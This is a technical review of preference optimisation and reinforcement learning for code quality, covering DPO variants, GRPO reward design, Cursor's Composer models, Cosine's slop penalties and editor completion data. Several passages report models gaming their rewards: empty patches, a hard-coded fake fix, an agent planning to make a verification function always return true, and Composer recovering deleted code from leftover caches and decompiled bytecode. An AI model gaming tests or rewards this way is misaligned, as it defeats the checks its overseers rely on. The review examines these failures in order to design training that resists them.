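The table shows averages over the six models. For every preference except security, it gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of five programs passed all the tests and met the criterion, such as being more efficient than the solution supplied with the problem. The security row gives the percentage of programs that were secure on a separate benchmark. APO combines the two losses.

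| Preference | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | APO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 15.5 |
| Security | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| No code smells | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 13.4 |
| Low complexity | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 14.5 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 12.6 |

The results fit the first prediction well. SFT clearly beat DPO on correctness, security and code smells, and adding DPO after SFT either made little difference or did some harm.

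The evidence for the second prediction is much weaker than Yin and colleagues suggest. On average, adding DPO after SFT helped only with conciseness. It improved efficiency for four of the six models, but each gained only one or two problems out of 500, and another model lost 13. On complexity, SFT alone was better for five of the six.

DPO did have a narrower benefit. Among programs that passed all the tests, the average share that were more efficient than the supplied solution rose from 83.6% after SFT to 86.2% after SFT and DPO, and the average share that were more concise rose from 92.6% to 96.0%. So DPO seems to have made working programs fit the preference better, but somewhat fewer programs worked. CodeUltraFeedback's model also passed fewer tests after DPO than after SFT alone. A team that tests every answer and discards the failures might accept a lower pass rate in exchange for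 better working programs.

Ten professional engineers checked whether the complexity and conciseness measures match human judgement. They agreed with the complexity measure on 94.6% of 355 comparisons and with the conciseness measure on 96.0% of 347. However, they judged the model's program simpler in 90.1% of the complexity comparisons, so always rating the model's program simpler would have matched their judgements nearly as often. They judged only whether a program was simpler or shorter, not whether they would rather maintain it.

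APO, or Adaptive Preference Optimization, mixes the two losses:

loss = α × DPO loss + (1 − α) × SFT loss

Here α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the preferred answer. If α is 0.3, for example, DPO makes up 30% of the loss. Training therefore shifts from SFT towards DPO as the model learns to give the preferred answers higher probability.

On average, APO beat SFT followed by DPO on all three preferences in the second group, and it took 219 minutes on the correctness data instead of 344. On the first group, it did worse than SFT on code smells for all six models and averaged 1.5 points lower on correctness, though Yin and colleagues call the two comparable. SFT alone took 122 minutes and looks like the better choice for correctness.

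### When two patches share most of their text

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including those unrelated to the preference. Say that a first draft of the shop's 12-line patch has a line that rounds prices to whole euros, and the corrected version changes only that line. The tokens before it and their context are the same in both answers, so their contributions cancel. The tokens after it are also the same, but they follow different text, so their contributions don't cancel exactly. DPO makes these correct lines more likely after the good line and less likely after the bad one, which teaches the model very little about rounding.

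Training on such similar pairs can also make the preferred answer less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that this tends to happen when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical analysis of the updates.

*Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Target-DPO, the published version of IterPref. Target-DPO uses 59,000 debugging pairs of the same kind as IterPref's. It compares the failing and final versions of each program line by line and penalises only the tokens in lines of the failing version that don't appear in the final one. It still counts every token in the preferred program. In the rounding example, training would make the bad line less likely and the whole corrected patch more likely.

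The shared lines now count only on the preferred side, so they no longer cancel, and as a side effect training raises the probability of the entire correct program, much as SFT does. This seems to be important, because the model struggled to write complete programs when Wu and colleagues counted only the changed lines on both sides. Penalising one or two extra lines around each error also hurt performance, lowering one model's average from 69.6% to 64.1%.

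The main results, averaged over nine benchmark scores, were:

| Model | Before training | DPO | Target-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B-Instruct-v1.5 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 48.8% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 49.3% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9% | 41.1% | 55.3% |

Most of the large gain in the last row probably comes from SFT rather than from learning preferences. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a base model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. On a slightly different set of scores, it averaged 52.1% before training, 63.2% after SFT on the preferred programs alone, and 65.3% after Target-DPO with an added SFT term, so SFT can account for about 11 of the 13 points.

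The comparison with ordinary DPO is also a little unfair. When preference pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the preferred answers before DPO. Wu and colleagues generated their data with GPT-4o but ran DPO on each model without this step.

In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried Target-DPO on other models that had already had extensive instruction training, and most of the gains disappeared. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct stayed at 79.9% on HumanEval but fell from 74.6% to 72.5% on MBPP and from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Nechnech and colleagues trained only a small add-on to each model, for one pass through the data instead of three, and at a twentieth of the learning rate that Wu and colleagues used for models of this size. This lighter training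 could explain why the gains disappeared, but it less easily explains why some scores fell.

Their own method tests each function in a program separately, then rewards the functions that work and penalises those that don't. It builds on KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The tests were good at finding faults. Replacing the functions that failed with correct versions repaired 74.9% of the broken programs, compared with 1.2% when the researchers replaced functions that had passed. A model judge was a poor substitute because it wrongly failed nearly half of the working functions. In three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, the method beat ordinary KTO by about 1.5 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks and made almost no difference on the others.

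The tokens that matter are harder to identify for code quality. The shop's 12-line and 60-line patches share few lines, so Target-DPO would penalise nearly all of the longer patch, including lines with nothing wrong with them. Pairing the longer patch with a critic's revision of it would work better, because the critic would mostly change the duplicated code.

Other methods pick out tokens without comparing lines. *SkelDPO* (2026) applies the preference loss only to the parts of a program that most affect its speed. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on rejected tokens when it estimates that penalising them would interfere with the preferred behaviour. GAW-PO's approach could suit training for readability, because a bad patch usually contains plenty of good code.

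### Training the explanation as well as the patch

In *DPO-F+*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write better explanations of code repairs, using a rubric with seven criteria: conciseness, technical quality, explaining the reasons, being easy to follow, completeness, being easy to act on, and relevance to the context. The rubric changes with the reader. For a novice, being easy to act on means code to paste in and a quick check that it works, while for an experienced developer it includes a plan for undoing the change.

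The training data began with 53 solutions by novice programmers to three exercises. Automatic rewriting, such as renaming variables, turned these into 534 programs. Three large models then wrote feedback on each program and a corrected version of it. Fang and colleagues accepted an answer if its code passed all the tests and GPT-4 gave the feedback an average score of at least 4 out of 5. Pairing accepted with rejected answers produced 6,284 pairs.

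An ordinary DPO pair doesn't record whether the preferred answer won narrowly or easily. DPO-F+ trains a small reward model on the pairs, freezes it, and adds its score difference, multiplied by a coefficient, to the DPO margin. Fang and colleagues wanted clear wins to cause larger updates, but their printed formula does the opposite. In the earlier example, the margin was 0.5 and the gradient weight was 0.378. Adding a scaled difference of 1 raises the margin to 1.5 and cuts the gradient weight to 0.182. Subtracting it would raise the gradient weight to 0.622, as intended. It isn't clear which version produced the results.

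Those results favour DPO-F+ over ordinary DPO. On the novice exercises, 8.4% of the corrected programs from the original CodeLlama-7B-Instruct passed their tests, compared with 10.9% after DPO and 14.2% after DPO-F+. GPT-4's average grade for the feedback rose from 3.09 to 3.18 with DPO and 3.79 with DPO-F+. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues, the original model solved 6, while versions trained on other issues solved 15 with DPO and 20 with DPO-F+. The five-issue difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

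The novice evaluation used the same three exercises as the training data, and GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and graded the final feedback. A second judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred DPO-F+ to DPO in 56% of comparisons on those exercises, a much smaller advantage than it had in GPT-4's grades. No developers tried to repair code with the feedback, so its practical value is untested.

### Settings and warning signs

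Many trainers start with β = 0.1. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because the policy needs to change less to reach a given margin on a pair. To reach a margin of 3, the two log-ratios must be 30 apart when β is 0.1 but only 6 apart when it is 0.5. Target-DPO averaged 69.7% across six benchmark scores with β = 0.1 and 67.5% with β = 0.5. If the model hardly changes during training, β may be too high. If it starts to repeat itself or fails tasks it used to solve, β may be too low or the training too long.

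The natural reference model is the SFT model that generated the answers in the pairs. If the answers came from elsewhere, SFT on the preferred answers brings the reference model closer to the data. If the reference model assigns a very low probability to both answers, the trainer has probably skipped a necessary SFT step.

It is essential to record the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers separately, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same margin, loss and weight as +2 and −3, but at −10 the preferred answer is about 22,000 times less likely than it was at the start of training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push both probabilities towards zero.

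*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the logarithm in DPO's loss. Cutting the rejected answer's probability from 2% to 1% lowers the loss as much as raising the preferred answer's from 20% to 40%, so training can lower the loss mostly by making rejected answers less likely.

Some decline in the preferred answer's probability is tolerable, since a task usually has many good solutions besides the one in the data. It becomes a problem when newly generated programs also pass fewer tests or get lower grades from reviewers. The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term for the preferred answer, which raised Target-DPO's average from 69.7% to 70.5%. Removing pairs with nearly identical answers can also help, as *Unintentional Unalignment* showed for models trained to refuse unsafe requests.

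Length can distort DPO much as it distorts reward models. Lowering every token's log-probability by 0.005 lowers the log-ratio of a 600-token patch by 3, but that of a 120-token patch by only 0.6. If the rejected patches are mostly long, the model can therefore reduce the loss by learning to write less, without learning to reuse code. A warning sign is that its patches get shorter everywhere, including where they should contain error handling or tests. To counter this, the data needs pairs in which the longer patch is rightly preferred.

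Some variants of DPO average the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of summing them, but this can give too little weight to a short passage that determines the outcome. *From Mirage to Grounding* (2026) trained a model either to write hardware code from a circuit diagram or to refuse. The first few tokens determine which it does, but they barely affect an average over hundreds of tokens of code, so the paper's method gives them extra weight.

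Pairs also become outdated, because the model changes while the answers in the data stay the same. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO gets no preference signal for an answer that never appears in the data. Old pairs therefore won't target faults the model has developed since.

Nechnech and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder with KTO, once on its own programs and once on a Qwen model's programs for the same problems. Training on the Qwen programs led to a lower score on LiveCodeBench (11.2% instead of 12.7%) but a slightly higher one on HumanEval.

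The usual fix is to train in rounds, each time generating new answers with the latest model and then having them judged. Developers of coding tools with many users can also collect new judgements from live sessions. Another round is due when the model keeps getting better at ranking old pairs but its new patches stop improving.

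## Reinforcement learning with a code-quality reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each of the model's attempts at a task, whereas DPO needs preference pairs. The score has to reflect both whether the code works and how good it is, and combining the two carelessly can teach the model to write nothing.

### Several attempts at each task

A common method is the group-based policy gradient, of which GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the best-known version. The model attempts the same task several times. For a coding agent, each attempt is a whole run of reading files, executing commands and editing code, and the reward depends on the state of the codebase at the end. The trainer then compares each attempt with its group:

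advantage = reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group

The update changes the log-probability of every token the model wrote in proportion to the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward across attempts. Attempts that score above the mean become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If success earns 1 and failure 0, and one of four attempts succeeds, that attempt has an advantage of 0.75.

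*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Cursor Research Team used this method to train Composer 2, a model for Cursor's coding agent. The team started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on code. It then ran reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real sessions in the product, never training on the same task twice. Some attempts at a task last so long that the model's weights change partway through, so the data is only approximately on-policy. When an attempt exceeds the model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so the model learns which details to keep.

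As a model improves, all its attempts pass on more of the training tasks, and it learns nothing from those tasks if the reward is based only on tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that this happened during that model's training, and that the company responded by selecting and creating harder tasks. Adding a quality reward is another option, because working patches for the same task are rarely equally good.

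### How an empty patch can go unpunished

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the shop's comma bug. Correctness, c, is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Quality, q, runs from 0 to 1 and could come from a reward model such as Themis, a rubric or a static analyser. One attempt is an empty patch, which gets a quality score of 1 because it contains nothing to criticise.

| Attempt | c | q | c + 2q | Advantage | c(1 + 2q) | Advantage |
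|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 lines, calls the helper | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 30 lines, own price parser | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 60 lines, copies the helper | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Empty patch | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

Under the sum, c + 2q, the empty patch earns the group's mean reward, so training does not discourage it. Training strongly discourages the 60-line patch, even though that patch fixes the crash. If the weight is w instead of 2, the empty patch's advantage is 0.375w − 0.75, so any weight above 2 would make the model more likely to submit an empty patch.

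With the product c(1 + 2q) as the reward, quality counts only if the patch works. The empty patch now has the lowest advantage, and the order of the three working patches stays the same. The 60-line patch still has a negative advantage, but only because other attempts scored higher. If the other three attempts had failed, its reward of 1.2 would have been 0.9 above the mean.

Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of correctness filter for tasks where running the code takes few resources. Their example is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only after the program passes its tests.

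A sum with a weight below 1 would also rank every working patch above the empty patch. But if all four attempts fail, the sum gives the highest reward to whichever looks best, and the model learns to write tidier code that still fails. The product gives all four a reward of 0, so they don't change the model.

Partial credit can let the empty patch win again. Suppose the shop has 20 tests and 19 pass before the fix. If c is the share of tests passed, the empty patch has a c of 0.95 and a reward of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, which is higher than the 12-line patch's reward. The gate should therefore require a patch to pass the tests that failed before the fix without breaking any others.

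Models do learn to exploit this loophole. Kadam describes REAL, a method that trains for security, maintainability and correctness together. Its developers included correctness because a policy rewarded only for quality had learned to write empty code or comments. All the reinforcement learning methods in Kadam's review that avoided this failure paired the quality reward with a correctness reward, as did Kadam's own training runs.

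### Wrong patches that pass the gate

A correctness gate catches only the errors that its tests cover. Suppose the fourth attempt, instead of being empty, adds one line that returns 1299.50 whenever the text is exactly "1.299,50". It passes because that is the only price in the test. If the quality scorer only counts rule violations, it gives the line 1.0, for a reward of 3. The group's mean reward rises to 2.25, and the advantages become 0.55, −0.25, −1.05 and 0.75. Training now encourages the fake fix more than the 12-line patch and discourages the genuine 30-line patch.

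Kadam makes the same point about special-cased solutions, which count as correct no matter how hard they are to maintain. The review also cites a training run at a leading laboratory in which an agent planned to make a verification function always return true.

Composer 2.5 found subtler workarounds. For some of its training tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working codebase, and the model had to reimplement it and pass the original tests. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Cursor discovered both workarounds with monitoring agents.

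These two workarounds would pass even a perfect test suite, because the resulting code may well be right, but the model practises searching for leftovers instead of programming. A special case is easier to catch, since hidden tests can use prices that the model hasn't seen, and a quality scorer that reads the patch can check whether it handles the general format. The trainer should clear caches and build products from the environment, and keep the tests that determine the reward where the agent can't edit them.

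### Why Composer 2 doesn't rescale its advantages

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This puts easy and hard tasks on a similar scale, but it causes trouble once every attempt works and only quality varies. Suppose four working patches have quality scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50:

| Quality | Advantage | After division by the standard deviation |
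|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| 0.49 | −0.01 | −1.41 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation is about 0.007, so dividing by it multiplies each advantage by about 141. For comparison, if only correctness counts and two attempts pass while two fail, the rescaled advantages are 1 and −1. A difference of one hundredth in quality would therefore produce a larger update than the difference between working and broken code. If the scorer is a model judge, that hundredth may be entirely noise.

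Composer 2 skips this division because, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, it gives far too much weight to small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct.

When every attempt in a group passes, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the trainer's control over the quality weight. The reward is then 1 + wq, so the advantages and their standard deviation are both proportional to w, and w cancels. A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 2.

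The team also removed the step in GRPO that divides an attempt's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −1.5, each token of a 100-token failure gets a push of −0.015, but each token of a 1,000-token failure gets only −0.0015. The division therefore punishes long failures less per token, and the model can drift towards writing more when it is wrong.

### Rewards for style, communication and effort

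Composer 2's main reward reflects correctness, brevity and adherence to software engineering principles. The Cursor team added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished.

It also watched for new habits during training and added rewards to correct them. At one point, the model began writing long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Later or earlier in training, it stopped using its other tools and did everything through the terminal. Tests probably wouldn't detect either habit. A readability judge could even encourage the comments, as the judge used by Weyssow and colleagues might have done. So trainers have to read samples of the model's work throughout the run as well as track the reward.

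A further penalty concerns how much work the model does before it finishes:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−p) − 1) / (k(1 − p))

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls and final message, the tokens that tools return, and the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and p set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and p = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). It rises by 2 points as x goes from 0 to 3, but by only about 0.3 as x goes from 99 to 102. The model therefore has a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly, but loses little reward for a few extra steps in a long investigation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once, to this penalty.

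This mainly penalizes effort rather than patch length. A 60-line patch probably receives a slightly larger penalty than a 12-line one, because the model submits its edits through tool calls. But searching the repository for an existing helper is also penalized, so a strong penalty could encourage the model to duplicate code. A trainer could check for this by measuring how often the model searches before it adds a function.

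Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering sessions, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The share of tasks solved in at least one of several attempts also rose during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the model learned to solve some tasks it couldn't solve before. But these figures measure accuracy and include the effect of the additional training on code, so they don't show how much the style rewards improved the patches.

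### Feedback at the point of the fault

A single reward at the end of a long run corrects local faults poorly. Suppose an agent writes 300 messages and duplicates the shop's helper function in the 140th. A lower final reward makes all 300 messages slightly less likely, including those that correctly diagnosed the crash. It takes many groups of runs to distinguish the fault from the rest.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more direct signal. The trainer inserts a short hint just before one of the model's messages and records the model's token probabilities with the hint present. It then removes the hint and trains the model towards those probabilities for that message only. In Cursor's example, the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the available tools. In the shop's case, the hint could be "The checkout code already has a function that reads this price format". Cursor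 used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors.

Training for security has a similar problem. Secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few tokens, such as a call that cleans user input, and a reward for the whole program barely distinguishes those tokens from the rest. Kadam lists several methods that focus training on them, including SRCode, which rewards individual tokens.

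Local feedback needs something that can find the fault and write a good hint. It also teaches the model only what it would already do if reminded. It seems well suited to teaching code reuse, since a model that knows about a helper function can usually call it. It would work less well for design decisions that the model gets wrong even with a hint.

There is little outside evidence on whether Composer 2.5 writes better code. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) reported that Composer 2.5 scored 25.6% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, below Kimi K2.7 Code's 30.1%, but beat that model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 76.0% to 72.7%. They work for Cognition, which makes both FrontierCode and a competing agent. Composer 2.5 also builds on the older Kimi K2.5, which they didn't test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Composer's training.

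Cursor has since moved on from the Composer models. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product was renamed Grok Build in November. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on a broader mix of data, using reinforcement learning on difficult problems in software and other knowledge work. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor used a longer run weighted towards tasks that take many hours. The current models may therefore have been trained differently from Composer 2.

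### Cosine's penalties for slop

Cosine, another company that makes coding agents, used reinforcement learning specifically to reduce low-quality code. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) lists four faults that lower the reward even when a patch works:

- **Complexity**, such as needless branches, deep nesting or over-engineering.
- **Duplication**, where the model writes new logic although the codebase already has a suitable function.
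- **Dead code**, such as unused variables and imports.
- **Departure from local patterns**, where the edit ignores the conventions of the surrounding code.

The training also rewards small patches and the reuse of existing abstractions. The model proposes edits, a checker verifies that they work, a grader assesses their quality, and the reward combines the two results. The grader works in a reconstruction of the surrounding codebase, so it can detect copied functions. This scheme addresses the shop's 60-line patch more directly than the other reward schemes discussed here.

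Cosine reports that its model, Lumen Outpost, improved by about 28%, or 5.6 percentage points, over Kimi K2.6 on the Slop-Bench benchmark. These figures imply a rise from about 20% to about 26%. The post doesn't give the penalty weights or the model's correctness before and after training, so it doesn't show whether the code became less correct as it became cleaner. It also doesn't compare Lumen Outpost with a version rewarded only for passing tests, which would be the best way to show that the penalties caused the gain.

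The total penalty needs a cap, or a model can score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a working patch. If a working patch earns 1 point and the 60-line patch incurs penalties of 1.3, its total is −0.3, while an empty patch scores 0. Composer learned a similar evasion when it was trained on live use. It asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits because, according to Cursor, it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. A cap of, say, 0.8 would keep the score of every working patch above that of an empty one.

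Each penalty can also favor worse code if the grader applies it regardless of context. For example, a duplication penalty could train the model to call the checkout helper even in a shop where the helper's rounding would corrupt the accounts. The dead-code penalty is the safest of the four to automate, because an unused import is a fault in almost any project.

### Can a static check replace the tests?

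Running tests is slow, so some trainers use cheaper rewards. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on four small models. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write text from left to right, while DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start with a fully masked text and fill it in over many passes. The rewards were:

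- **format**, for an answer from which a program can be extracted
- **syntax**, for code that Python can parse
- **similarity** to a reference solution
- **static checking**, the code's score from the analyser Pylint, divided by 10
- **execution**, the share of tests passed

Each model was trained with GRPO on 1,438 hard programming problems, for up to 719 updates. The table shows the average of the study's five benchmark scores, in per cent.

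| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Static checking | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Execution | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to tests, because it did better than execution for three of the four models and took about half the training time for the two left-to-right models. Their evidence is limited, since each figure comes from one training run and the difference for Seed-Coder is negligible. Static checking also lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with extra tests, from 84.1% to 78.7%, or nine more failures out of 164 problems.

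The study's benchmarks measure only whether programs pass tests, so the results show how much training on a static check raises or lowers correctness. They don't show whether training on Pylint's score made the code more readable, although Pylint also checks for style problems and complexity.

These results are milder than those in REAL for quality-only rewards. None of the models collapsed, even though the static reward had no correctness gate and required only that the code could be parsed. Pylint also reports errors such as undefined names, so its score partly measures correctness. The runs were also short, and a penalty kept the models close to a reference model. A longer run with a weaker penalty might have gone worse.

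Ouyang and colleagues also tried combining rewards, either by summing them or by introducing them one at a time and moving on only when the model did well enough at the current stage. They didn't try a product with a correctness gate. For DiffuCoder, summing the format, syntax, static checking and execution rewards lowered the average from 53.9% to 50.0%, while the staged version gave 54.0%. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the sum gave 71.1% and the best staged version gave 72.6%, the same as execution alone. The staged version ends by training on tests, so it avoids some of the conflict between rewards.

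According to the study, the diffusion models were more sensitive than the left-to-right models because of how they generate text. That may not be the only cause, because the two kinds of model were also trained with different settings. For example, reward scaling was on for the left-to-right models and off for the diffusion models.

### Costs outside the target

Rewarding one dimension of code quality can make another worse, but researchers seldom check for this. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a dimension of quality that they weren't trying to improve. Most concern efficiency or security, and only a minority concern maintainability. None of the methods that Kadam highlights for their influence or reported gains has evidence of its effect on an untargeted dimension. Almost no published evidence therefore shows whether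 training a model to write faster code makes that code harder to read.

More is known about correctness, though the results are mixed. Training for security seems to reduce correctness only slightly on the benchmarks that the methods' developers chose. But some earlier methods show large losses on a measure that requires code to be both secure and functional. Training for efficiency tends to produce programs that are faster but more often wrong.

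Some of the reported quality gains are also hard to interpret because training and evaluation use the same measure. REAL evaluates code with the same program analysis it uses for its reward, and it checks maintainability with MyPy, a tool that finds type errors. Code can pass every MyPy check and still contain a copy of the shop's helper.

Length can distort these rewards, as it does reward models and DPO. Kadam cites research on general chat models in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains from RLHF, but found no study of code that controls for this effect. Analysers have the opposite bias, towards short code, but the two biases may not cancel when a trainer combines an analyser with a model judge.

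Noise is another problem with rewards for speed. In measurements that Kadam cites, running times varied by 12%, while processor instruction counts varied by only 0.03%. If the measured times of four equally fast programs differ by a few per cent because the machine was busy, the policy learns from that noise, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. Instruction counts avoid most of this noise, but they miss delays such as waiting for a database.

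## Learning from accepted and rejected completions

Tests, analysers and model judges score code without involving the developer who will use it, but a code editor can record that developer's reactions many times an hour. Most editors with AI features show inline suggestions, or completions, as grey text that the developer can accept with the Tab key or ignore by continuing to type.

Developers' decisions to accept or reject completions are attractive as training data because a completion is often a fragment that can't run on its own, which makes tests hard to use. Masud and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for completion mostly relies on similarity to reference code, or on preference pairs built from such code. A developer who presses Tab to accept a completion is at least responding to the suggestion itself.

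### What an editor can record

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the Microsoft team that trains the model counts the suggestions shown in the editor and how many of them developers accept, explicitly dismiss, or ignore by doing neither. The team also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes, which shows when a developer accepted code but soon deleted it.

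Suppose a developer working on the shop's export feature types "price =" and the editor suggests a call to the checkout helper. Pressing Tab or Escape is a fairly clear sign that the developer accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the developer keeps typing, the suggestion may have been wrong, but the developer may also have missed it or found it quicker to type the same line by hand. Treating every ignored suggestion as a rejection therefore labels some good code as bad.

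Companies have used these records to rank suggestions, to decide whether to show one at all, and to train the generator, which is the model that writes them.

### Ranking a list of suggestions

In *All You Need Is Logs*, Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues (2022) worked on an older kind of completion, the pop-up list of names that could come next. In JetBrains' editors, a static analyser produced the list and hand-written rules ranked it. The researchers replaced the rules with a small decision-tree model. For Python, the model used 188 features of each item, such as how many typed characters it matched and whether the developer had chosen it before. The editor calculated these features on the developer's computer and sent them without the code.

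The list item that the developer ended up with was labelled correct, and the rest were labelled incorrect. This applied even when the developer typed the whole name by hand, as long as it was on the list. A list could therefore supply a label even if the developer didn't select anything from it, whereas an ignored grey suggestion usually can't.

Bibaev and colleagues used 54,540 completion sessions for training and tuning, and tested the model on 72,131 sessions from other users a week later. The model put the right item first 87.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the rules. They then ran an A/B test, randomly giving 477 people one of two versions. The average number of characters typed per session fell from 2.073 to 1.832. The share of sessions in which people picked an item rose from 24.7% to 29.2%, but this rise was not statistically significant by the researchers' threshold.

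### Deciding whether to show one

A grey suggestion takes time to read even if it turns out to be useless. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when it is worth showing one. Under their assumptions, the editor should stay silent unless

P(accept) > (reading time + waiting time) / (time to write the code by hand − time to fix the accepted code)

If a suggestion appears instantly, takes 3 seconds to read, replaces 20 seconds of typing and needs 5 seconds of fixing, the threshold for the probability of acceptance is 3 / (20 − 5), or 20%. In practice, the researchers could hardly predict reading times, so they predicted only the probability of acceptance and compared it with fixed thresholds.

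The data came from two weeks of GitHub Copilot use by 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. One model used the code and the programmer's recent behaviour to predict, before Copilot generated a suggestion, whether the programmer would accept it. If the prediction was uncertain, Copilot generated the suggestion and a second model took it into account in a new prediction. The two models could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot could have skipped generating 12.9% of the suggestions.

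A stricter setting of the filter hid 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but their figures imply a rise to only 38%. Out of 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5. The filter hides 52.9, including 4.6 that they accepted, which leaves 17.9 accepted suggestions among the 47.1 still shown. Programmers would also have lost a fifth of the suggestions they accepted, which the acceptance rate does not measure.

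That study only replayed old logs, but *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on JetBrains' users. Users saw only 31% of the completions that JetBrains' model generated, and accepted 31% of those they saw. A "trigger" model decides whether to request a completion, and a "filter" model decides whether to show the result. The researchers evaluated both on about 486,000 completion requests in four programming languages, then ran A/B tests. The table shows relative changes, with an asterisk where the change wasn't statistically significant.

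| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 278 | 205 | 157 | 3,511 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Explicit cancellation rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

The filter raised the acceptance rate by a third or more, but it probably reduced the share of users' code that came from completion. None of the three falls in that share is significant on its own, but they are consistent with each other and with the offline results. The filter groups also had fixed rules that blocked code that wouldn't compile, so the learned model may not explain the whole increase in acceptance.

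The trigger model's threshold should have stopped about 20% of requests, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think users changed how they worked and created more occasions for a completion. Replaying old logs can't predict a change like that.

### How Cursor Tab learned when to stay silent

A separate filter leaves the generator as it was. For Cursor Tab, the completion feature of the Cursor editor, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, trained the generator itself to make fewer unwanted suggestions. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

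0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

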